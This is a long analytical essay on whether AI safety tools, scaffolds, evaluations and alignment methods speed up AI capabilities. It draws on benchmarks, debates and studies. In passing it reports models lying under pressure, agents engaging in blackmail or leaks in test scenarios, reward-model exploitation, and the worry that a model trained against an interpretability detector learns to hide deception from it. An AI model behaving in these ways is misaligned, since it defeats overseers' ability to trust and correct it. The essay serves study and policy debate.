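The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the setting was the same with and without the adapter, the adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. It also made the test cheaper, because the model kept its plans and didn't have to generate them again.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The two scores came from different models and different harnesses. With the standard harness, the new model scored about 55 points higher than the old one. Better memory in the harness added another 36 points, so the harness accounted for a large part of the rise, though less than the new model did.

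The adapter also may not have added a new ability. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during long tasks, and the standard harness discarded it, so the adapter mostly restored the conditions the model was trained for. A builder who improves a model's performance by fixing a poor scaffold may be doing the same, in which case the gain mainly shows how much the old scaffold held the model back.

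Google's co-mathematician is a better example of a scaffold raising a model's score. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored 48% in a blind test by Epoch AI, while the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19% alone. Zheng and colleagues designed it for ordinary commercial models with no special training, so an outside organisation could build something similar. But the comparison doesn't hold computing fixed, because the system can put many agents on one problem, and some of them can use Gemini Deep Think, a more intensive way of running the model.

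Land's puzzle solver is harder to interpret because it uses three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It scored 72.9% on ARC Prize's non-public test. GPT-5.2, which makes 21 of the 29 attempts and does all the judging, scored 52.9% alone at its highest effort setting. Some of the 20-point gain may therefore come from the other two models. The solver cost $38.99 a puzzle, compared with $1.90 for GPT-5.2 alone, although failed requests to the models probably inflated Land's bill. Land describes a rival's score of 54.0% as the result of a standalone Gemini model, but in his own table he attributes it to a refinement system by a company called Poetiq, so the score belongs to a second scaffold that did much worse than his.

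Other comparisons give very different results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey of agents and their harnesses, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33.6% of the software problems in a benchmark with one harness and 53.6% with another. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of five models on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, in which changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 28 points. The researcher registered the study's design in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

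But *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three harnesses on 50 programming tasks and found differences of no more than 8 points, most of which could have been due to chance. The harnesses differed far more in token use, with the least efficient using 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the most efficient. For routine programming, a better scaffold may mainly make the same work cheaper. Lower costs help the model spread to more users, even if it can't do anything new.

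### A month on RE-Bench

Coordinal Research, a start-up that has since wound down, built a scaffold to automate safety research. In early 2026, it tested the scaffold, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. The scaffold's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, for about $30,000 of computing.

RE-Bench has seven tasks, each with a working but mediocre solution for the agent to improve. The normalised score is

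(agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result),

where the reference is a good solution by a human expert. A score of 0 means no improvement, 1 means the agent matched the expert, and there is no upper limit. Suppose, with invented times, that a training program takes 300 seconds at the start and the expert got it down to 200. A score of 0.547 would mean about 245 seconds, and 1.624 would mean about 138.

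Coordinal reported these figures itself and removed outliers before averaging. It found results significantly above the expert's on only three of the seven tasks. If the other four averaged no more than 1, those three must have averaged about 2.5, so the overall mean overstates how consistently the scaffold did well.

The starting score was probably too low as well, because faults in the connection between the scaffold and the test had hidden what Sonnet 4 could already do. Some of the month's work went on fixing them. Coordinal also tuned the scaffold on the same seven tasks it reported results for, in about 17 full runs and 77 shorter ones, so the scaffold might do less well on other tasks.

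Even with these reservations, a very small team appears to have got far more AI research engineering out of an unchanged model for less than the price of a new car. That should worry critics more than a literature-search tool does, because laboratories need the same engineering to build better models. But Coordinal's founder saw little point in pursuing the result, since newer models already matched or beat it, according to their developers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had also made one of Coordinal's earlier scaffolds redundant.

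### Converting scaffolds into training

Scores on different tests are hard to compare. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues tried to put them in a common unit by asking how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. They took a model trained with an amount of computing *C*, measured its score with the improvement, and estimated the amount *C′* that an ordinary model would need to reach that score. The compute-equivalent gain is

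*C′* / *C*.

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs with a scaffold like an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10²⁴, the gain is 5.

Most of the improvements studied had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. When a model produced 100 answers to a mathematics problem and a checking model chose the best, the combination beat a model trained with 26 times as much computing, but cost about 200 times as much to run. An agent built on GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 at short programming tasks, which implies a gain of more than 10, for about 80 times the running cost.

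These numbers are now mostly out of date, and they were rough even when they were published. Davidson and colleagues took results from other people's papers instead of running experiments, and several of the improvements involved fine-tuning. They also found that step-by-step reasoning helped newer models much less. A gain on one test may also disappear on another. One model with a calculator, a search engine and a translator did better at mathematics than a model with 20 times as much training, but the tools hardly improved its translation.

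A deeper problem is that the unit often can't be applied to the scaffolds that matter most today. A bare model can't run an experiment or search a database, however long it is trained, so there is no *C′* to compare with. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many agent scaffolds. They suggested comparing one agent design with another instead, as most of the recent studies do.

### Gains that the next model absorbs

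Whether a gain in elicited ability should count as an advance in capabilities depends partly on how long it lasts. If the next model can do the same thing from a plain prompt, the scaffold only gave its users that ability sooner.

There is good evidence that models often catch up with what tools add. The survey that found a 20-point spread between harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet found almost none for the later Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 76.8% with a harness of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a much more elaborate one. Land submitted his solver in December 2025, and by the time he wrote it up, new models were closing the gap at a fraction of the cost.

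*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) helps explain why. In its experiments, "student" models were trained to reproduce what a smaller model did with a scaffold. Large enough students matched the scaffolded model and then overtook it. A larger model can therefore learn to carry out by itself a procedure that started as code around a smaller one.

The trend doesn't hold for every kind of work. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of ten models in which better models gained less from a harness when fixing specific bugs, but more when doing open-ended work on a whole codebase. This may be because stronger models can use tools and long plans that would confuse weaker ones. If so, as models improve, harnesses will matter less for short tasks and more for the long research projects that worry critics.

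Gains from access should last longer than gains from instructions. A future model may no longer need a scaffold that tells it to check its sources, but it will still need a connection to the database of new papers, because its training can't include papers published later. *Harness-1* (2026) illustrates what instructions and organisation can add. It tested GPT-5.4 with three harnesses for finding documents, and the share of relevant documents in the final selection was 51%, 81% and 85%. A better model might do its own sorting and make the richer harnesses unnecessary, but it would still need access to the collection.

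The range of tasks a tool improves also matters. A harness that only finds documents does little for someone planning a cyberattack, unless documents are what they lack. Davidson and colleagues consider methods such as step-by-step reasoning and choosing between several answers fairly general, and a calculator narrow. Agent designs tend to be general because most long tasks require planning and error correction.

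Google made the co-mathematician for mathematics, but its design of a coordinator, parallel workers and critical reviewers could organise research in many fields. A safety group that publishes a similar design has contributed a general method, even if its own version only handles safety papers.

### Whether to use up the overhang

If better scaffolds would let today's models do much more, someone will probably build them eventually. Safety researchers disagree about whether it is better to build them now.

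Paul Christiano, whose research centre then ran the evaluation team that became METR, argued in 2023 that speeding up the development of agents built on existing models might be neutral or even good. Like Ought, he thought it was safer to build powerful AI out of steps that people can understand. When the scaffold handles more of a task, an agent can also reach the same level of ability with a weaker model, which he thought was less likely to deceive its developers.

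He also worried about the overhang. While companies spent billions on larger models and only millions on agents, the neglected improvements would pile up like "dry tinder". A sudden burst of investment could then make AI much more capable quickly. Making some of them early would leave fewer for later, when progress would be more dangerous.

Christiano put rough numbers on this. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, and that an extra day would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. By then, researchers could study the dangerous systems directly and governments would be paying more attention. If *r* is the share of the day that comes back and *v* is how much more a later day is worth, the balance is

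*r* × *v* − 1.

With his figures, 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the effects cancel. He considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable for *r*, which gives a balance between −1 and 0.8 days, so the effect could be good or bad.

The evidence that models absorb scaffolds is relevant to *r*. If the next model would have had the ability anyway, the scaffold's head start ends when that model arrives, and almost the whole day is recovered. That is good news for builders, unless people used the scaffold in the meantime to build the next model sooner. We can fairly safely assume that nobody uses a tool for checking treaties this way, but that assumption is much less safe for a tool that does AI research engineering.

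Christiano guessed that better agents were good on balance, but he expected them to attract investment and was hesitant about speeding them up on purpose. He strongly discouraged people from doing so as a safety strategy, because capabilities researchers would make the same improvements anyway. He more firmly recommended publishing information about what existing agents can and can't do. He guessed that the benefits of this were five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration, since policymakers and the public had more to learn from it than the people already building AI.

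One critic doubted that future agents would consist of readable steps. They expected labs to train agents on whole tasks, which would teach the models to plan internally and make them harder to check. Christiano replied that such training would add little, and that reasoning out loud and using tools would become more important. He was right about tools, but the ARC-AGI-3 results support the critic on readability. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra carries its ideas from move to move in readable notes. The adapter carries over hidden reasoning instead and scores much higher.

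In 2025, a researcher who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture argued that overhangs were being overlooked because developers release new models before anyone has found out what the old ones can do. Safety frameworks often rely on tests of ability, so if the testers use a weak scaffold, a model may be well past a threshold before anyone notices. The researcher wanted developers to explore their existing models fully before training new ones.

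The Conjecture researcher shared Christiano's fear of an overhang, but this argument leads to a different remedy. Christiano thought that using up some of the overhang early might help. The researcher warned that methods for getting more out of weak models would probably work on stronger ones too, so studying the overhang could itself advance capabilities. On that view, the safe course is to stop training new models, since each one makes the overhang bigger.

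Other participants doubted that the overhang was large. One thought it had stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out many abilities during training. This participant guessed that using far more computing power on each answer might give users the abilities of models 6 to 12 months ahead, but would cost too much to be practical. Another pointed out that METR had put a lot of work into its scaffolds and gained less from it than from waiting six months for better-trained models.

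One participant, however, expected much larger gains in areas that developers had put less effort into than programming. For example, when Anthropic had Claude run a small shop, Claude made many mistakes, and Anthropic thought that better tools and more careful prompts could fix a lot of them. Coordinal's result, a few months later, also suggests that tools can make a large difference even in a technical field, although newer models soon closed the gap.

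The researcher from Conjecture concluded that organisations that test AI with weak scaffolds underestimate the danger and wrongly reassure people, but that those that use strong scaffolds and publish them help everyone get more out of the models. An evaluator can avoid part of this dilemma by publishing its scores and keeping a strong scaffold private, though outsiders then have to trust scores they can't reproduce. A group that builds a tool for others doesn't have that option, since its users get the extra ability along with the tool.

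## Whether alignment work ends up improving the models

Researchers developed three methods for safety, and laboratories have used them to train more capable models, so the effects have reached every customer. Each method gives a model feedback on which of its answers are better.

### Learning from human feedback

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested a way to teach AI systems goals that people can recognise but can't specify, such as a good backflip or a helpful answer. Their purpose was safety, because a system that pursues a badly specified goal may do harm. They showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. They trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the choices, then trained the robot to score well with the reward model. This took about 900 comparisons, which is less than an hour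 of a person's time.

If a reward model gives two answers the scores *a* and *b*, it usually estimates the chance that people prefer the first as

1 / (1 + *e*ᵇ⁻ᵃ).

With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

OpenAI applied the method to its GPT-3 model in 2022 to make InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3. The model got worse at some tasks, such as translation and reading comprehension, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI greatly reduced it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text.

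The small model had far less knowledge than GPT-3, so human feedback had mostly trained it to use the knowledge it had. This training made the model much more useful and cost very little. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way later that year, and the other leading laboratories also adopted human feedback.

### How much human feedback sped up AI

Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023. He argued that researchers had to get the simple method working before they could properly study its harder problems, such as models that learn to mislead the people rating them. He also thought RLHF had contributed little to companies' profits so far, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF themselves once they needed it. His "wild" guess was that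 his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

A 2022 forum post, *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn't discussed more*, gives some support to the claim about companies. It compares InstructGPT to a student bluffing through an exam, and points out that anyone building a question-answering system has a reason to stop the bluffing.

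One critic replied to Christiano that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that human feedback was the main reason. Christiano gave more credit to the free chat interface and to the public suddenly realizing how good the models had become. He had seen only modest differences between two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, although only the second was trained with reinforcement learning.

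But another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on the answers that human reviewers rated highest. Both models had learned from human feedback, so comparing them tests only what reinforcement learning adds.

The critic's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so erratically in February 2023 that the critic considered it commercially useless. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning. Another participant blamed poor training instead, because older models without reinforcement learning had not repeated themselves as Sydney did.

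When the two put numbers on their views, they were closer than they had seemed. The critic estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so an extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of it. Christiano was probably happy to accept that, and guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to human feedback, which implies that the method itself brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

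Another participant argued that if companies would have developed human feedback anyway, Christiano's work had no effect, good or bad. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters. That seems right, both for the earlier profits and for the earlier start on the harder safety problems.

### Constitutional AI

Human ratings are slow and expensive, and people may not be able to judge the work of models much more capable than themselves. In December 2022, Anthropic tried letting a model do some of the judging, using a short list of principles that the company called a constitution.

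First, the model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer according to one of the principles, and rewrote it. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compared pairs of answers. Its choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness in training the reward model, but people still rated helpfulness.

Anthropic's stated purpose was to make models harmless without making them evasive, and to find a way of supervising models that would still work as they improved. In its tests, people found the new model less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harm, and about as helpful. Anthropic didn't claim that the model had become better at anything else.

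Other developers were interested in cheap AI feedback. In 2023, Google researchers trained one model to summarise text using AI feedback and another using human feedback. People preferred the first model's summaries to those of an ordinary fine-tuned model 71% of the time, and the second model's 73% of the time, so the two kinds of feedback worked about equally well. The researchers estimated that AI feedback cost less than a tenth as much as human feedback.

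The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had used the constitutional AI approach to train its V3 model on tasks where no program can check the answer. V3 voted on the quality of answers, and DeepSeek said this significantly improved the model's results in subjective evaluations. DeepSeek could read Anthropic's paper on the approach but had no access to Anthropic's models or code for this work.

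### Process supervision

Process supervision, which Ought also favoured, rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, so that the model learns to reason in ways people can follow and approve of.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on mathematics problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions, and a reward model learned from the labels to estimate the chance that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these chances. A solution with ten steps, each 99% likely to be correct, would score 0.90. If one of those steps were only 50% likely to be correct, the score would fall to 0.46.

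For each test problem, a model wrote 1,860 solutions and the reward model picked one, which was correct 78.2% of the time. Accuracy was 72.4% with a reward model trained only on final answers, and 69.6% when taking the most common answer. Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", because the method they considered safer also worked better. They hoped this would encourage laboratories to adopt the method, but didn't know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

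The 5.8-point gain doesn't come from a clean comparison, since the two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, although a smaller controlled experiment also favoured process supervision. An earlier DeepMind study of easier problems found that both methods led to about the same number of correct answers, but process supervision led to fewer reasoning errors. The 5.8-point gain came from choosing better among a model's attempts, as in a scaffold, and OpenAI didn't use the reward model to train the model that wrote them.

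It is less clear what this work contributed to later systems. In 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to reason at length, but didn't disclose whether it rewarded individual steps. DeepSeek tried rewarding steps for its R1 reasoning model and listed this among its unsuccessful attempts. It found steps hard to define and to judge, and warned that a model can learn to exploit the reward model. For mathematics, DeepSeek instead trained R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

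In late 2025, DeepSeek returned to process supervision, which checks the reasoning itself, for a system that writes proofs, because a proof needs more than a correct final answer. Process supervision is an alignment method that can raise accuracy, but there is little public evidence that today's reasoning models depend on it.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

These cases don't show how often alignment work improves models, because people remember the methods that caught on. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined more broadly whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability.

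They first combined 26 chat models' scores on a dozen ordinary tests, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capability score. They chose the combination that captured the most variation between the models, about 71% of it. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. Identical rankings have a correlation of 100%, opposite rankings −100%, and unrelated ones about zero. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

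| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people like | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering very hard science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
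| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks rose strongly with capability. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The results also depended on the measure used. The Brier score, one way of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had only 20.1%.

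The correlations don't show that work on ethics or truthfulness makes models more capable. Children with bigger feet read better because they are older, and teaching a child to read doesn't make the child's feet grow. Similarly, a model with more training tends to do better at both ETHICS and mathematics, so the correlation doesn't show what would happen to its mathematics if someone improved only its ethics.

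Ren and colleagues make a different argument, about incentives. If a popular safety score rises with general ability, a laboratory can improve the score by building a more capable model and call the result safety progress. They argue that this happened to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that surpass their supervisors, as people increasingly used the term for process feedback and better mathematics scores. Hendrycks, a co-author, had already argued for avoiding capability externalities, and the paper gives only a couple of examples of this shift. But the later history of GPQA fits their account. It was designed for experiments in supervising AI and has become a standard test of capability.

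Later studies have separated safety from ability more carefully. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asked models factual questions neutrally to learn what they believed, then pressured them to say something else. A model that changed its answer under pressure had lied, whether or not its belief was true. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy but −59.9% with honesty. A laboratory therefore can't expect to improve its honesty score on this test just by training a larger model.

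The pattern is less consistent for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured models' general knowledge with two tests, including GPQA. Models that scored higher completed more tasks (correlation 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the comparison from 21 models to 40, and they consider their results exploratory.

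*PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak relationship between models' general ability and their tendency to behave dangerously. But *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that models better at following instructions were generally safer. Whether ability and safety rise together seems to depend heavily on the kind of safety measured and the models tested.

### The same model before and after safety training

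A better way to look for side effects is to test a model's other abilities before and after applying a safety method. The results so far are mostly small changes or losses. *ReSI* (2026) reports tests of a safety-training method on four models. For three, scores on a broad knowledge test changed by between −0.9 and +2.3 points, and GPQA scores stayed level or rose. The fourth lost more, and all four got slightly worse at following instructions. These were single runs, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

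Larger losses are also common. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which human feedback reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and another in which better safety came with larger losses of general ability in a reasoning model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that the fixes Anthropic's agents found may harm abilities that nobody tested.

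Safety training often reduces a model's performance, but in the famous cases it improved the model. One reason is that laboratories choose which methods to adopt. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests adding text about well-behaved AI to a model's training data, and reports only a marginal effect on general ability. It argues that developers are more likely to use a safety method if it is simple and reduces performance only slightly. The methods that reach frontier models are therefore unusually likely to do little harm to performance or to improve it. Someone who looks only at those methods will overestimate how much the average alignment project improves capabilities, though not how much the successful ones do.

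These tests also don't measure much of what made human feedback valuable. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some academic tests, but people greatly preferred its answers. A builder who reports only unchanged mathematics scores could miss a change that makes the model far easier to sell.

### Tests that become training targets

Evaluations can also improve models by guiding which training changes a laboratory keeps. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 changes and keeps the five that most improve the model's score on a hard mathematics test. The test has then shaped the next model, even if no model trained on its questions. If a program can mark the answers, the laboratory can also turn the test into a training environment, where a model attempts tasks and the marks determine how its weights change.

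The dispute over FrontierMath concerned this kind of use. According to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), OpenAI commissioned the benchmark and was the only AI company with access to it. Epoch AI wanted to show the public how well AI could solve new, difficult problems. It told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's funding only if they asked, and later called this a mistake.

After the funding became widely known in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it could still use the scores to choose between training methods.

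Epoch AI has since promised to own its future benchmarks, disclose who pays for them and give AI companies equal access. These changes would make comparisons between companies fairer, but companies could still optimize their models for the benchmarks, and equal access might help more of them do so.

Besiroglu and three other employees then left to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for automating work. This upset people who had seen Epoch AI's research as a way to prepare for powerful AI and now saw former staff trying to bring it about. Epoch AI replied that it doesn't exist to incubate companies and that its staff hold very different views. Another co-founder had left to start Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of scheming.

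Epoch AI also says it is neutral on whether advancing AI is good, and accepts that many of its projects may advance it. It will continue such projects if their main purpose is to improve public understanding. This is more candid than claiming to have no effect, but people who want slower progress have little reason to be reassured.

Building a good test and building a training environment both require inventing realistic tasks, defining success and preventing cheating, so the skills are hard to separate. Keeping a benchmark private can keep its questions out of training, but its makers can still apply what they learned from building it to other work. Tests of dangerous abilities can also become targets for improvement, as METR's RE-Bench did for Coordinal.

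### Selling tools that shape training

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from the activity inside its network. Their methods could help people check whether a model is being honest. In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire set out a plan called "intentional design", in which developers would use these methods during training to understand and control what a model learns.

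Many safety researchers distrust the idea of using interpretability in training. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* explains that if a laboratory detects "bad thoughts" and penalises them, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector can't see. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* wanted to keep interpretability as an independent test of alignment. Once a detector has been used in training, a clean result from it is weaker evidence that the model is aligned.

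The post defends the research. Its writer had worked on such methods, as had researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and at the safety organisation FAR, and thought the methods might be very helpful. The writer didn't know whether using them in frontier training would be good on balance, and saw that as a reason to study them. Goodfire's method may also avoid some of the danger, because it breaks each proposed change to the model into meaningful parts and chooses which to apply, instead of simply punishing bad thoughts. The person who raised this difference wasn't sure how much it mattered.

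A critic then assumed that the leading laboratories would be the main customers for the methods and pointed out that they openly aim to build self-improving superintelligence. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's co-founder and chief scientist, promised that Goodfire itself would not work on that. He thought the laboratories would make terrible customers because there are so few of them, they could easily build the methods themselves, and the methods would probably require major changes to their training systems.

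McGrath still would not rule out selling to them. Goodfire might want to offer tools for monitoring finished models, or methods that help alignment but also make models slightly more capable, such as ways to reduce invented facts. He would endorse using interpretability in a frontier training run only if Goodfire found a strong way to keep an independent test. The critic welcomed these answers but thought a leading laboratory might simply buy the company.

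Unlike a company building applications, Goodfire develops training methods whose purpose is to change a model's weights. In June 2026, it published a method for predicting and shaping what a model will learn from a dataset before training begins. Its customers may use such methods on small scientific models and never affect the frontier. But if a leading laboratory uses them to reduce how often a model invents facts, the model will become more capable as well as more honest.

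### Which tools reach the weights

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good outputs from bad ones, and human raters, a constitution, step-by-step labels and automatically marked tests all provide one. An alignment or governance tool is therefore more likely to affect later models if it evaluates a model's outputs than if it only uses them.

| Tool | What a laboratory could use in training |
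|---|---|
| Negotiation assistant or treaty checker | Very little, unless users share their transcripts |
| Literature-search tool | The step that checks each summary against its source |
| Expert corrections of a model's reasoning | The corrections themselves, as examples or ratings |
| Test of a dangerous ability | The tasks and the marking program |
| Deception checker | Its verdicts, as rewards and penalties |
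| Interpretability method for training | The whole method, since this is its purpose |

If an organisation keeps a checker and its results private, a laboratory cannot train on them, although it may invent something similar. But publishing the idea alone can be enough for a laboratory to use it, as happened with constitutional AI.

The deception checker is the hardest case. If a laboratory uses it only to inspect finished models, the weights stay the same and the checker remains independent of training. If the laboratory trains against it, the next model may be more honest, or it may only have learned to deceive in ways the checker misses, and the checker's results can't distinguish between these two outcomes.

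## How an organisation can support the claim that it does not accelerate capabilities

An organisation that says it does not accelerate capabilities may mean that it trains no models, that it spends little on them, that its scaffold does not help with AI research, that its users are not building frontier models, or that someone else would have built its tool anyway. Anyone with access to its business records can check the first two claims, but the last is very hard to check.

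### Training and spending

To show that it trains no models, an organisation can share its contracts with developers, the account settings that keep its data out of training, and its bills, which would include any fine-tuning. The bills should include those for rented chips, because an organisation can train an openly available model without any frontier developer knowing.

An organisation can truthfully say that it trains no models even if it sends a developer 2,000 corrected answers. An organisation making the claim should therefore also say, if true, that it shares no data for training and doesn't train anything on a model's outputs. These statements still don't cover any methods it publishes, which a laboratory may copy.

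The organisation's financial accounts also show what it spends. On a high estimate, fees of $1 million a year would bring OpenAI's progress forward by about ten minutes a year, so most non-profits can reasonably call their spending small. But some tools let users connect their own accounts with a developer and pay it directly. An organisation should include this spending in the total it reports. For example, if its own bill is $50,000 and 2,000 users each spend $1,000 a year through its tool, it should report $2.05 million.

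Coordinal's scaffold roughly tripled its score on AI research engineering for about $30,000 of computing, so a low computing cost doesn't show that a tool is weak.

### What the scaffold adds

An evaluator can measure this by giving the same model the same AI research tasks, on the same budget, with and without the scaffold. The runs without it should use a good ordinary coding agent, since AI researchers already use those.

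Unlike most people who test a scaffold, a builder making this claim wants a low score, and can get one by setting it up badly. An outside evaluator should therefore run the test, with time to tune the scaffold for the tasks as a laboratory would if it wanted to use the scaffold.

The test also has to be large. Suppose each run either succeeds or fails, and about half succeed. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two success rates is then about

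1.96 × √(0.5 / *n*),

where *n* is the number of runs with each setup. With 50 runs each, the margin is about 20 percentage points, so a scaffold that adds 15 points could easily seem to add nothing. Getting the margin down to 5 points takes about 770 runs each. In its 2025 funding pitch, Coordinal Research put its costs at roughly $100 for a reasonably sized research task, not counting specialised chips. At that price, the whole test would cost about $154,000.

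Few charities can afford that many runs. They can reduce the number needed by comparing the two setups task by task, or they can publish a wide margin and say so. A tool that can't run code or start experiments probably needs only a brief check. For any other tool, the organisation should repeat the test when it switches to a new model, because the new model may make better use of the same scaffold.

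### Who the users are

An organisation can check where its users work, forbid certain uses in its terms, and look at what people do with the tool. Without such checks, a user count is weak evidence. If 2% of Ought's roughly 10,000 monthly users in 2022 were doing AI research, those 200 or so people could have affected the pace of AI progress more than all the other users combined.

It is harder for an organisation to check what users do with its tools than where they work. Suppose users run 10,000 projects a year, 100 of which try to make models more capable. An automatic filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones. Staff would have to read all 585 flagged projects, and some users will have been promised confidentiality. When the users are alignment researchers, even a careful reader may struggle to tell whether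 an experiment is an attempt to make models more capable.

Many alignment researchers work for frontier laboratories. An organisation that makes tools for them can truthfully say that these users don't build frontier models. However, they have colleagues who do, and a user who learns to run a team of agents on alignment problems may later join those colleagues.

### Whether somebody else would have built it

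An organisation can support this claim with rivals' published plans or with the history of similar tools, such as Coordinal's. After winding the company down in 2026, Coordinal's founder concluded that frontier laboratories and the developers of the big agent frameworks build most tools of this kind by default, faster than an outsider can. Claude Code made one scaffold redundant and gained most of the functions of Coordinal's program for running several coding agents side by side. Features like Coordinal's oversight tools also appeared in other companies' products.

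This is one founder's explanation of a failure, and the founder gave others, including two splits with co-founders and an attempt to do three jobs at once. Still, anyone can compare the release dates of the competing products.

A replacement that was coming soon anyway limits the organisation's credit as well as its blame. Suppose a tool does *b* units of good and *h* units of harm a month, costs *c* units to build, and arrives *d* months before its replacement. Its net effect is

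*d* × (*b* − *h*) − *c*.

With the invented values *b* = 10, *h* = 1 and *c* = 50, the tool has a net value of 58 units if its lead is 12 months, but −23 units if its lead is three months, because the staff could have spent their time on something else. A short lead reduces the harm but never makes a harmful tool good, and it can make a good tool a waste of money. An organisation that tells critics someone else would soon have built its tool is therefore also giving its donors a reason to fund something else.

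The argument works better if the replacement would have been a different tool. Coordinal's founder had bet that AI would speed up research regardless, and that it would be good for safety research to benefit sooner. On that view, the harm would have come soon anyway, but the benefit to safety research would have taken longer. If the benefit lasts 12 months and the harm only three, the hypothetical tool has a net benefit of 67 units. This only holds if safety researchers can't get the same help from general tools when those arrive, and in Coordinal's case they mostly could. The argument is stronger for a tool that searches obscure treaty records, since large companies may never build one.

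An organisation can make its claim easier to test by writing down, before it starts building a tool, who it expects to release an equivalent and when. If nobody has released one two years after the predicted date, the claim was probably wrong. If somebody has, the claim is still not proven, because the organisation's own release may have given the rival the idea. Two groups might also each be right that the other would have built the tool, even though nobody would have built it if both had held back.

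### Keeping a tool private

Organisations can also take precautions. Coordinal Research planned to keep its core infrastructure private, give only vetted alignment researchers access to it, and publish only the research produced with it. It also planned to develop safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The plan had a gap, because the research due for publication included benchmarks and code, and laboratories can train models on benchmarks. Vetting is also limited, because it can establish what somebody works on today but not what they will do with the experience.

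The alternative is to release the code openly. Researchers with no money can then use the tool, other groups can fix its faults, and anyone can test whether it helps with AI research. But every laboratory also gets the code, and the organisation can't take it back. How much a laboratory gains depends on what it already has. Coordinal's experience suggests that the leading laboratories would soon have had something as good, so an open release of its scaffold might mainly have helped smaller developers catch up. If a scaffold contains a new idea, keeping the code private could keep that idea from the leading laboratories for a while.

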